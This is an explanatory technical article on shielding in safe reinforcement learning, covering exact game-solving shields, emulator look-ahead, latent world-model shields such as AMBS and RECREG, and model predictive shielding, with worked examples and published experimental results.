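# Shielding agents with learned world models to predict constraint violations

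## What an exact shield guarantees and what it assumes

Shielding is a method for keeping an automated agent, such as a drone or a game-playing program, out of states its designers have forbidden. A separate component, the shield, checks each action the agent proposes against a safety requirement and replaces the actions that fail. Roboticists call it a safety filter. Much of the work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and, without a shield, will try harmful actions along with useful ones.

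To check an action, a shield needs a model of the environment that predicts what the action would lead to. Classical shields use a model that somebody wrote by hand or extracted from a simulator, but nobody has such a model for a robot in a cluttered kitchen. The alternative is a world model, which learns to make these predictions from data, and a shield that relies on one inherits its mistakes. How serious that is depends on what an exact shield would have guaranteed. An exact shield, whose model covers all safety-relevant behaviour of the environment, comes with a mathematical proof that rests on assumptions.

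### A drone, a building and some wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the basic terms with a delivery drone on a grid. The drone's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moves to the north, east, south or west. Wind from the south-west makes the outcome uncertain. From cell 4A, next to a building, the action "north" takes the drone to cell 4B with probability p and into the building at 5B with probability 1 − p. These are called transition probabilities. Each state also has a safety label, and the building's cells, 5A and 5B, are labelled "unsafe". With a reward added for each step, this becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

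A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted less. The trained policy, usually a neural network, is called the task policy and proposes the agent's actions.

Training for reward teaches agents some caution, but not reliably. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) defines 43 safety properties for Atari games and tests seven trained agents on them. Safe behaviour correlated with high scores (0.69), yet 24 of the properties were violated by every agent, and only four held for all agents. One of the 24 was keeping a gun from overheating, which only requires the agent to stop firing for a moment.

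### Solving the game in advance

Most later work builds on the shield introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). One example in the paper is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres each second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

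The designer first writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) requires that the tank never overflow, and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. The method handles safety requirements, which are those where every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety requirement, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive.

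The abstraction is a coarse, finite description of the environment that keeps only what matters for the requirement. For the tank, it includes the flow rates but not the heater's energy use, which the agent has to discover for itself. The abstraction contains no probabilities. It must be conservative, meaning that it must permit everything the real tank can do and may permit more.

An algorithm then combines the requirement and the abstraction into a safety game between two players. The environment player picks the next observation from those the abstraction permits, the system player picks an action, and the system player loses if the requirement is ever violated. The algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the unsafe states. In each round it adds every state from which the environment can move the game into the set whatever the agent does, and it stops when there are no more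 states to add. In the drone example, cell 4A is added in the first round, because a gust can carry the drone into 5B whether it heads north or east. Later rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps. The remaining states form the winning region.

At run time, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the system in the winning region whatever the environment does next. In the tank example, a game with 602 states, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would bring the level to 100.

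Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that every run of agent, shield and environment together satisfies the requirement, and that the shield always leaves at least one action open. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which taking that action would leave a non-zero chance of breaking the requirement no matter how the agent behaved afterwards.

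Both guarantees hold relative to the abstraction. If the abstraction is right, the shield accepts no unsafe actions (false passes). It may still reject many safe ones (false blocks), because an imprecise abstraction allows for disasters that can't actually happen, and a shield that guards against all of them still counts as minimally interfering. If the abstraction is wrong, neither guarantee holds. When the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game used to construct the shield moves to a "paradise state", where the system player has won permanently and every action is allowed from then on.

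A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield (or pre-shield) gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield (or post-shield) checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The post-posed kind is easy to add because it works with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield. During training, however, it is unclear what reward a rejected action should get, since the environment rewards the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

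### When some risk is unavoidable

Absolute safety is often too much to ask. If other aircraft may behave in any way whatever, no flight is safe. A probabilistic shield therefore accepts an action if the risk stays below a threshold ε over a look-ahead horizon of h steps, the stretch of future that it checks. Write x_h(s) for the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It equals 1 in unsafe states. Elsewhere x_0(s) = 0, and

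x_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. For the drone in 4A heading north, the sum is p · x_{h−1}(4B) + (1 − p), so the risk is at least 1 − p however safe 4B may be.

Even with exact probabilities, a threshold on each action does not bound the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of four steps, at each of which a risky action fails with probability 0.1 and a cautious one never fails. The total risk must be at most 0.1. The shield allows the risky action at every step because it calculates the risk from that step onward, assuming the agent will be cautious afterwards. An agent that always takes the risky action fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. To avoid this, the shield needs some memory of the risk already taken. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De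 le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) provides this through a budget that the shield carries from step to step.

### Checking a few steps with the real program

Solving the game requires a model small enough to traverse. Software can sometimes generate this model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that does so with a single command for a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles. Generating a model is harder for Atari games because their rules are embedded in an emulator, the program that imitates the old console.

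Bounded prescience shielding, Giacobbe and Kroening's method, uses the emulator as the model. Before each action, the shield simulates the game H steps ahead and allows only actions that begin at least one safe path of that length. It then takes the allowed action that the policy ranks highest. With n actions there are up to n^H paths, which is almost 1.9 million for the full Atari set of 18 actions and H = 5. The shield rarely has to check them all, because it tries the policy's own path first and explores others only if that path leads to a violation.

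With H = 5, the shield made two standard agents, DQN and IQN, satisfy all the "shallow" properties, those whose violations always stem from the last ten frames or fewer. But with or without the shield, DQN had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN had none for 21. Model error cannot be the cause, because the shield uses the game emulator itself as its model. The problem is that the shield looks only five steps ahead. In the bowling game, a ball that misses every pin left the player's hand hundreds of frames earlier, so by the time the shield can foresee the miss, no action can prevent it.

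The same problem can occur in the water tank. Suppose the level is 95 litres, the agent proposes to open the valve, and a shield checks two seconds ahead. In the worst case the level rises to 97 and then 99 litres, so the shield allows the action. The valve must then stay open for another second, which overflows the tank, and closing it early breaks the other rule. The system has reached a state where a violation is unavoidable, even though the model is exact. Solving the full game avoids this problem, and *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) accordingly compares the classical shield to bounded prescience with an infinite horizon. When no safe path exists, the bounded shield returns control to the original policy.

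### The premises

The exact guarantee needs all of the following.

1. The model covers the true dynamics. Most shields fix their abstraction at design time and take it as correct, as *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. If the environment then changes, the shield may also fail in the other direction, by blocking useful behaviour or keeping the agent from ever finishing its task.

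2. The labels are correct. Giacobbe and Kroening could read some violations off the game's life counter or score. For others they had to write rules about pixels of certain colours in certain places, and they call these the labels most prone to mistakes.

3. The shield has the true current state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study cases such as an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. The dynamics are exact, but a neural network sometimes misreads the aircraft's position, and an ordinary shield then performs a flawless check on the wrong state. Their shield tracks every probability distribution over positions that fits the observations and allows an action only if it is likely enough to be admissible under all of them. The version with a proof does not scale to their largest test models.

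4. The check reaches far enough, either over the whole future, as in the solved game, or at least past the point where every violation becomes unavoidable.

5. A safe action remains available. Inside the winning region this follows from the proof. An agent that starts outside it, or gets there because another premise failed, has no such assurance. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that shields can lead agents into "stuck" states with no allowed action even when perception is perfect. The designer then needs a fallback, such as braking or landing, and the fallback works only from what the literature on backup policies calls recoverable states.

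### What learning changes

The smallest change from an exact model is to keep the finite list of states but estimate the transition probabilities by counting. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tried this on a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state-action pair. At small and moderate sample sizes, a shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often missed the required safety probability. The agent still collected good rewards, so the problem could not be detected from the rewards alone.

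Their own shield puts a confidence interval around each probability and assumes the worst values inside the intervals. It met the threshold wherever they could build it, but with too few samples the intervals were so wide that no shield existed. Each safety figure comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof, which holds with 95% confidence, is stronger evidence than the experiment. The proof requires the designer either to know which transitions exist or to assume a minimum probability for each, because counting samples cannot show that a transition which never occurred is impossible.

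A robot with a camera has no list of states to count over. World models deal with this by learning the states too. The best-known family is Dreamer, whose third generation Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It has these parts:

- A recurrent state h_t, the model's memory, which a network computes from the previous step: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where a is the action.
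- An encoder, which compresses the current image x_t, given h_t, into a short code z_t. The pair (h_t, z_t) is the latent state, the compact summary on which all predictions rest.
- A transition predictor, which guesses the code from h_t alone, without the image.
- Prediction heads, small networks that read the reward, and whether the episode continues, off the latent state. A decoder reconstructs the image from it.

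Training fits the outputs of the decoder and heads to what actually happened, and the predictor's output to the encoder's code. The trained model can then run without a camera by feeding each predicted code back in as the next input. This produces a rollout, which is one simulated future. Given five images and a list of actions, Dreamer predicts the next 45 frames of a video. It uses rollouts to train its policy but doesn't look ahead when it acts. A shield would run rollouts when the agent is choosing an action, and would need one more head to predict the safety label. Latent shielding, a method by He et al., adds such a head.

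With a learned world model, the dynamics, the labels and the current state are all estimates. The change in the dynamics matters most. An abstraction may err only by including behaviour the environment cannot produce, which causes false blocks. A learned predictor is trained to fit its data as closely as possible and can err in either direction, so false passes become possible again. The label head has to generalise from the violations in the training data, and the latent state from which prediction starts is itself inferred from past observations. The lookahead is chosen rather than estimated, but it is finite, as with the emulator. The shield uses all these estimates to judge whether a safe action remains, so it can report one that does not exist or miss one that does. He et al. accept that their framework loses the formal guarantees of classical shields.

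## Checking a proposed action by simulating it in a latent world model

The shield for Atari games looks ahead in an emulator. When no emulator exists, a shield can look ahead in a learned world model instead. He et al. did this in 2021 and called it latent shielding. Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli developed the idea into approximate model-based shielding (AMBS). AMBS looks further ahead and learns its own backup policy, which takes over when the shield rejects an action. Both methods reduce violations, AMBS by more than 90% in some games, but some violations remain in most published tests.

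### Latent shielding

The safety head that He and colleagues added to Dreamer classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. During training, the environment returns a label after every step indicating whether the agent has violated the safety requirement, and the head learns to predict these labels. The training loss weights violations three times as heavily as safe steps.

To check a proposed action, the shield goes through these steps:

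1. It starts N rollouts from the current latent state, each beginning with the proposed action.
2. It takes all later actions from the task policy, with some random noise added so that the rollouts cover more of what might happen.
3. It marks a rollout as unsafe if the head labels any of its H simulated states "unsafe".
4. If the share of unsafe rollouts exceeds a threshold ε, it rejects the action and tries the agent's other actions until it finds a safe rollout. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

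With the settings listed for the grid-world experiments, 20 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, the shield rejects an action at the fourth predicted violation.

The emulator shield accepts an action if at least one safe path follows it. The latent shield instead estimates how often the agent would violate a constraint if it followed its task policy after the action. This takes much less computation because the shield simulates only futures the agent is likely to choose, rather than all n^H possible paths. But it can also reject an action that a safe path follows. Suppose a car is approaching a cliff slowly enough to stop, but its task policy would brake too late. The emulator shield lets the car continue for now because a safe path exists, while the latent shield rejects the action because the car goes over the cliff in most rollouts. So even with a perfect world model, the latent shield may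 accept or reject the same action in the same state depending on how good the task policy is.

To train a task policy that rarely needs correcting, He and colleagues replace the environment's reward with a fixed penalty whenever a violation occurs or the shield intervenes. They also leave the shield off early in training, when the world model is still too inaccurate to use for checking actions.

They tested the method in two environments. In the first, the agent sees a small image of a grid and collects targets while avoiding red squares. On a fixed grid, the average number of violations per 500-step test episode fell from 2.25 without a shield to 0.30 with one. On randomly generated grids, it fell from 33.7 to 4.50. An agent with an emulator shield, which looks ahead using the true dynamics, had no violations in either case. The agent with the learned shield earned more reward than both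 that agent and the unshielded one.

The second environment is the car on the cliff road, whose controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action. When the controls stuck half the time, agents with the latent shield averaged 0.18 violations per episode, compared with 0.22 with the emulator shield and 0.54 without a shield. He and colleagues suggest that the learned model handles randomness better, but the difference between the two shields is far smaller than the spread between episodes. The emulator shield also had to round the car's acceleration to one of four values. When the controls stuck only a tenth of the time, the unshielded agent had no violations in testing, and adding the latent shield lowered its reward from 10.76 to 8.57.

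These figures are for trained agents, averaged over five training runs. The benefit was smaller during training, when total violations fell from 2,306 to 1,262 on the fixed grid but only from 15,309 to 14,018 on the random grids. Some violations during training are unavoidable because the head can learn to recognize them only from examples. An emulator shield doesn't need to learn from violations, and agents trained with one committed no violations on either the fixed or the random grids.

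### From 15 simulated steps to a horizon of 30

The grid-world shield looked only two steps ahead. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the example of a robot among vats of acid to show what such a shield misses. Looking two squares ahead, the robot avoids the vat beside it but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat, the same kind of trap as the water tank at 95 litres.

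Longer rollouts would reach the vat, but a learned model's errors accumulate with each simulated step. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore stop simulating after 15 steps and use a learned function, called a safety critic, to estimate the future safety cost from there. The first version used DreamerV2. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) switched to DreamerV3 and gave the method its name.

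AMBS starts from a definition of safety as a probability. Let Ψ be a requirement that each state either meets or breaks. For a car it might be

Ψ = ¬collision ∧ (red light ⇒ stop),

meaning no collision, and a stop at every red light. A run of n steps satisfies *bounded safety* if Ψ holds in all its states. A state s is safe enough if

P(Ψ holds in s and for the next n steps, when the agent follows the task policy) ≥ 1 − Δ,

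where Δ is the tolerated risk. The risk x_h(s) that an exact probabilistic shield computes is the smallest that any behaviour could achieve. Bounded safety, like the latent shield, concerns the risk under the task policy.

AMBS adds three components to DreamerV3.

The *cost head* predicts a number instead of a safe/unsafe label. Its target is 0 if Ψ holds in a state and a constant C if it does not. This lets the model spread its uncertainty over neighbouring steps. For example, if a crash is coming at either step six or step seven, the head can predict part of the cost at each.

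The *backup policy* is a second policy that learns in the world model as the task policy does, but it minimises predicted cost and ignores reward. It replaces the search through other actions and the random choice at the end. If engineers already have a reliable fallback, such as braking a car, they can use that instead.

Two *safety critics* each estimate the total future cost from a state if the task policy continues, with later costs weighted less by a discount factor γ. The shield uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate costs, which would cause false blocks. Another head predicts violations so that training can treat the first violation as the end of the episode and ignore any costs after it. This keeps the critics' target from exceeding C.

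For a rollout of H steps, the shield then computes

cost = Σ γ^(t−1) · ĉ_t + min(v₁, v₂),

where the sum runs over steps 1 to H − 1, ĉ_t is the predicted cost at step t, and v₁ and v₂ are the critics' estimates for the last simulated state. The rollout counts as safe if this cost is below γ^(T−1) · C. In the experiments H is 15 and T, the look-ahead horizon, is 30. The reasoning behind the threshold is that a single violation at step t costs γ^(t−1) · C, which shrinks as t grows. A violation at step 30 lies exactly on the threshold, and anything later falls below it.

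This works if the future after step 15 is certain, but a critic estimates an average over possible futures. With a discount factor of 0.997, the value Goodall and Belardinelli list in their next paper, the threshold is about 0.92 · C. If half the continuations from the last simulated state end in a crash, the critics should output roughly half of C, and the rollout counts as safe unless the simulated steps have already added enough cost to push the total over the threshold. Beyond step 15, the shield therefore mostly catches violations that are almost certain, such as a conveyor belt carrying the agent into acid, rather than less certain ones, such as a crash at a busy junction.

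### One decision

In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that must not be hit, run out of oxygen, or surface without a rescued diver. Suppose the task policy proposes to dive.

The shield simulates the dive 512 times. Every rollout begins with the same action and then follows the task policy, but the rollouts differ because the world model and the policy both sample randomly. In each one, the shield adds up the predicted costs, adds the lower critic estimate, and compares the total with the threshold. If the total is too high in five rollouts because an enemy hits the submarine, then 507 of the 512 are safe, a share of 0.9902.

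The pass mark is 1 − Δ + ε. Here ε is a margin for error in the estimate, whereas in latent shielding it is the threshold. With the paper's settings, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, the pass mark is 0.99, so the submarine dives. One more unsafe rollout would lower the share of safe rollouts to 0.988, and the backup policy would choose the action instead.

The requirement tolerates a 10% risk, but the shield rejects an action once about 1% of its rollouts are unsafe. If the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.09 of the true one, an estimate of 0.99 guarantees a true probability of at least 0.9. Goodall and Belardinelli prove bounds on the estimate's error, provided the world model is accurate enough. This margin also makes the shield block actions that meet the requirement. If the simulated risk of a dive is 2%, about ten of the 512 rollouts will be unsafe on average, and the shield will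 reject the dive about 94% of the time, although the risk is a fifth of what the requirement allows. Setting the threshold at 1 − Δ − ε would remove most of these false blocks but let through more unsafe actions.

Each action in these experiments lasts four frames, so the full 30-step horizon covers 120 frames. This is far longer than the emulator shield's five-step horizon, but still too short for the bowling game, which would need hundreds of frames.

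### Five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five games, using safety labels from the emulator-shield study. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and counted every violation during training. They compared AMBS with plain DreamerV3 and with a version of DreamerV3 that has a Lagrangian penalty. This penalty subtracts predicted cost from the training objective and increases the weight of that cost while it stays above a limit.

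| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 | Violations, Lagrangian penalty | Violations, AMBS | Best score, DreamerV3 | Best score, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

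AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game, but the reduction was much larger in some games than in others. Violations fell by 97% in KungFuMaster and by 21% in Enduro, a racing game in which the agent must not crash. IQN and Rainbow, two older agents that use neither a world model nor a shield, had 129,012 and 108,000 violations in Enduro, fewer than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli don't know why, but they suggest that DreamerV3 may suit this game less well.

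The shield's settings give a rough benchmark for the violation totals. Ten million steps contain about 333,000 stretches of 30 steps, so if each stretch carried the tolerated 10% risk, about 33,000 would contain a violation. KungFuMaster and Assault stay below that number. Enduro's total is four times as high, although one crash may count as a violation on several consecutive steps. The target is modest, since a shield that met it exactly could still allow tens of thousands of violations.

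Each agent was trained only once because computing power was limited. Two runs of the same reinforcement learning program can differ a great deal, so small differences in the table mean little, and even the thirtyfold increase in the Seaquest score needs to be replicated. That score is also the best from a single episode, which may have been lucky. The drops in DoubleDunk and KungFuMaster are too large to dismiss as easily. It remains unclear which part of AMBS is responsible for the improvements. The comparison does not include latent shielding, and Goodall and Belardinelli later listed a closer study of the method's key components as future work.

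AMBS also gives little protection early in training, since the agent must learn the world model, the critics and the backup policy from scratch. For small environments with a finite set of states, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shield that estimates transition probabilities while the agent explores. This shield may start out conservative, then adapts as the estimates improve. An untrained neural network has no comparable tendency towards caution, and its early predictions can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

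### When the task policy and the shield fight for control

In several of the Atari games, higher scores came with fewer violations. Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to one goal after another while avoiding hazardous areas. Scoring well there can conflict with avoiding violations, because the shortest route often leads through a hazard. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) found that plain AMBS produced widely varying returns on these tasks.

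They offer this explanation as a hypothesis. When a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, the task policy proposes driving straight on, the shield predicts a violation, and the backup policy brakes. At the next step the goal is still straight ahead, so the same sequence repeats. The robot stays out of the hazard but doesn't drive around it.

Further training may not resolve this conflict between the policy and the shield. DreamerV3 trains the task policy on rollouts in the world model, and AMBS doesn't apply the shield to these because a simulated violation does no harm. In the rollouts, the robot crosses the hazard, collects its reward and receives no penalty, so the policy keeps learning a route that the shield always blocks. Latent shielding addresses this by penalizing the agent whenever the shield intervenes. The Atari version of AMBS had dropped such penalties as unnecessary.

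Another possible remedy is to choose a better replacement action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that shields often choose the replacement at random or use a fixed fallback. Their shield simulates the safe alternatives and picks one by its predicted value for the task, so the agent can get around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. They demonstrated it in grid worlds with a safe simulation of the environment available, which is an easier setting than driving by camera.

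Goodall and Belardinelli instead change what the task policy learns. Their starting point is the policy gradient, a standard training rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the return G_t that followed it. They tried three modifications:

- The penalty critic (PENL) replaces G_t with G_t − α · G_t^C, where G_t^C is the predicted future cost and α is a fixed weight. Crossing the hazard still earns the reward for the goal, but the policy now pays for it.
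- The probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), which they adapt from earlier work, also subtracts the cost but first multiplies G_t by a ratio. The numerator is the probability of staying safe if the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy. The denominator is the probability of staying safe if it follows the backup policy from the start. If accelerating leaves a 1% chance of staying safe and the backup policy would have had 98%, the reward that follows counts for about a hundredth of its value.
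- Counter-example guided policy optimisation (COPT) takes its name from model checking, where a counter-example is a run that breaks the requirement. It reduces the weight of the reward in rollouts that contain violations, and subtracts the cost as well.

The stated aim of COPT is to scale the reward from unsafe rollouts to zero, but with the listed settings the reward falls gradually as the number of unsafe steps rises. A rollout with no violations keeps about 72% of its reward, one with a single unsafe step about half, and one with five unsafe steps about 2%. The penalty for briefly crossing a hazard therefore comes mostly from the cost term that COPT shares with the other two methods.

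The next table shows violations during training, with the final return in brackets, all averaged over five runs. Training lasted 1 million frames for PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and 1.5 million for PointGoal2, which has more obstacles. CarGoal1 uses a robot that is harder to steer.

| Task | AMBS + PENL | AMBS + PLPG | AMBS + COPT | DreamerV3 + Lagrangian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 (17.3) | 13,937 (17.8) | 10,766 (18.2) | 24,996 (19.2) |
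| PointGoal2 | 29,720 (10.6) | 30,673 (10.3) | 30,839 (9.2) | 52,157 (15.8) |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 (8.9) | 13,236 (5.9) | 14,500 (6.0) | 28,639 (11.2) |

The shielded agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations than the agent with only the Lagrangian penalty. In PointGoal1, the difference in return was small and within the margin of error. In PointGoal2, their return was 33% to 42% lower, although they were still improving when training stopped. These results are better evidence than the Atari table because each agent had five runs. However, they don't isolate the effect of the shield, because no unshielded agent in the comparison has any of the three penalties.

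In these short runs the simplest method, PENL, did slightly better than the others. But when Goodall and Belardinelli trained the agents on PointGoal1 for 10 million frames, ten times as long, the PENL agent appeared to diverge, meaning that its behaviour got worse instead of settling. Its final return was 16.6, against 19.5 for PLPG, 18.7 for COPT and 19.7 for the Lagrangian agent. PLPG and COPT remained more stable. The margins of error on these returns are around 2 points, so the training curve is stronger evidence of divergence than the final return. The long runs cover only one of the three tasks, and Goodall and Belardinelli say that the convergence of PLPG and COPT needs more study.

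### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have since applied the same basic design to robotics. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a common arrangement in which engineers train a safety classifier on top of a world model, and a filter switches to a safe policy when the robot gets too close to unsafe states.

The same 2025 paper also describes a variant that plans ahead at run time instead of using a learned critic and safe policy. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a latent transition model with an ensemble of cost critics, whereas AMBS has two. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a Dreamer-style recurrent latent model to predict the risk of actions that language-model agents propose.

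*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the direct successor to AMBS, uses rollouts to estimate the risk of taking the proposed action and then switching to the backup policy, whereas AMBS assumes that the task policy continues. The car near the cliff may now drive on as long as the backup policy could still stop it, even if the task policy would brake too late. This removes the false blocks that a poor task policy causes, but the check now depends on how good the backup policy is.

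RECREG also limits the risk of the whole run, whereas AMBS applies the same risk limit separately to each decision. In an episode of T steps with a total risk limit of ε, RECREG allows each action a risk of at most ε/T. For a limit of 10% over 1,000 steps, that is 0.01% per action. Counting violations in rollouts can hardly verify so small a risk, because even 512 rollouts without a violation are compatible with a risk more than fifty times higher.

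The method can handle rules that depend on the past, such as one requiring a valve to stay closed for three seconds, by adding a small automaton that tracks what has happened. Goodall and Belardinelli prove their guarantees for small environments with a finite number of states, which are the focus of most of the paper. They also outline a DreamerV3 version with latent rollouts and safety critics, and report that it reliably reduces violations compared with similar DreamerV3 methods while achieving good returns. Its guarantee depends on a correctly calibrated model. The paper extends the earlier work but doesn't show how well the single-run Atari figures would hold up in further runs.

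*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel et al., 2026) departs further from the original design. Its world model predicts latent states without reconstructing images and receives no safety labels. An additional network translates the predicted latent states into the vehicle's movement, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image. The shield checks geometrically whether the vehicle would enter an unsafe area, allowing for a margin of error measured on separate data. It keeps the beginning of a plan only if the vehicle could stop safely afterwards.

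The design also makes the planner and the shield less likely to conflict. The planner generates many candidate plans and takes a weighted average that favors the better ones. The shield corrects each candidate before it is averaged, so the planner works with routes that the shield would allow. The shield then checks the final plan too, because averaging a safe route to the left of an obstacle with a safe route to the right may produce a route that hits the obstacle.

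In a simulated task of parking a tractor with a trailer, the shield reduced the share of unsafe trials from 34.4% to zero and raised the success rate from 60.4% to 82.3%. There were no violations in 288 trials across all three parking tasks, though the true rate could still be about 1%. The proof covers less than the experiment because it applies only to a plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, addresses safety only at the end of each block of actions, and assumes that a safe backup manoeuvre exists at the start.

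## Recoverable states, backup policies and learned safety values

A violation can become unavoidable before a short rollout reveals it, as in the water tank at 95 litres. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its shield looks half a second ahead. The car covers 5 m in that time, so the shield accepts every action until the wall is 5 m away. If the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s², it needs

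v² / 2b = 10² / (2 · 5) = 10 m

to stop, where v is the speed and b the braking. The shield intervenes 5 m too late, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

A recoverable state is one from which the backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the backup policy is full braking, the recoverable states at 10 m/s are those at least 10 m from the wall. A shield that only lets the agent move from one recoverable state to another doesn't need to check for crashes far into the future, because the backup policy can avoid them from every state the agent reaches.

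Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup policy. A car 8 m from the wall might still be able to swerve around it, but if the backup policy can only brake, the state is not recoverable and the shield has to block it. The recoverable states are those in the safety game's winning region from which the backup policy can keep the car safe.

The shield's decisions also depend on its model. Suppose a learned model overestimates the car's braking deceleration as 5.5 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the predicted stopping distance is then 10² / (2 · 5.5), or about 9.1 m, while the true distance is 10 m. If the wall is 9.5 m away, the shield simulates a full stop, predicts that the car will stop 0.4 m short of the wall, and accepts the action. The real car hits the wall at just over 2 m/s. At this speed, the shield accepts any action that leaves the car between 9.1 m and 10 m from the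 wall, where a crash is certain. The width of this strip grows with the square of the speed. At 30 m/s it is more than 8 m wide, and the worst impact is at about 9 m/s. A longer look-ahead wouldn't help, because the simulation already runs until the car has stopped.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turned recoverability into a test that a robot can run before each action. The designer supplies a backup policy and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. For a car, standing still with the brakes on is an example. The shield then does the following:

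1. It simulates the proposed action for one step, which gives the next state x′.
2. From x′, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If this simulation reaches the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, x′ is recoverable, and the shield accepts the proposed action.
4. If the simulation enters an unsafe state, or the N steps run out first, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

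Running out of steps counts as a failure. A small N therefore makes the shield block some safe actions but doesn't make it pass unsafe ones, whereas a shield that only searches for violations lets more unsafe actions through when its horizon is short. The backup policy doesn't have to finish its manoeuvre, because after one step of braking the shield tests the task policy's next proposal and returns control if the test succeeds.

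The test needs little computation because it checks only the current state, and the work for each action grows only in proportion to N. Solving the safety game in advance covers every state, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The safety proof is by induction. When the system takes action a in state x, it moves to state f(x, a). The inductive step is that if the current state x_t is recoverable, then so is x_{t+1}. Since recoverable states are safe, a system that starts in one stays safe forever.

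- At the start, the system is in the invariant set by assumption, so its state is recoverable.
- If the shield accepts action a, it has found f(x_t, a) to be recoverable, and f(x_t, a) is the next state.
- If the shield rejects the action, the backup policy acts. Because x_t is recoverable, the backup policy's path from x_t runs through safe states into the invariant set. The next state lies on that path, so the rest of the path leads from there to the same set. If x_t is already in the invariant set, the next state is too.

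The proof relies on exact dynamics in three places. The state that the shield simulates for the proposed action must match the actual next state, the backup policy's simulated path must match the path the real system would take, and the invariant set, which the designer derives from the same equations, must be invariant under the real dynamics. In the braking example, the backup policy stops the car in simulation, but the real car hits the wall. Once the shield wrongly approves an action in this way, the last case of the proof no longer applies, because the backup policy takes over in a state that isn't recoverable. Bastani also assumes deterministic dynamics and accurate perception of obstacles.

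Most robots have some resting state that can serve as the invariant set, such as a quadcopter hovering or a walking robot standing upright. Bastani's backup policy combines a recovery policy, which brings the robot to rest, with an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, starting from states that the task policy tends to reach. A poor recovery policy makes fewer states recoverable, which lowers performance but doesn't weaken the proof.

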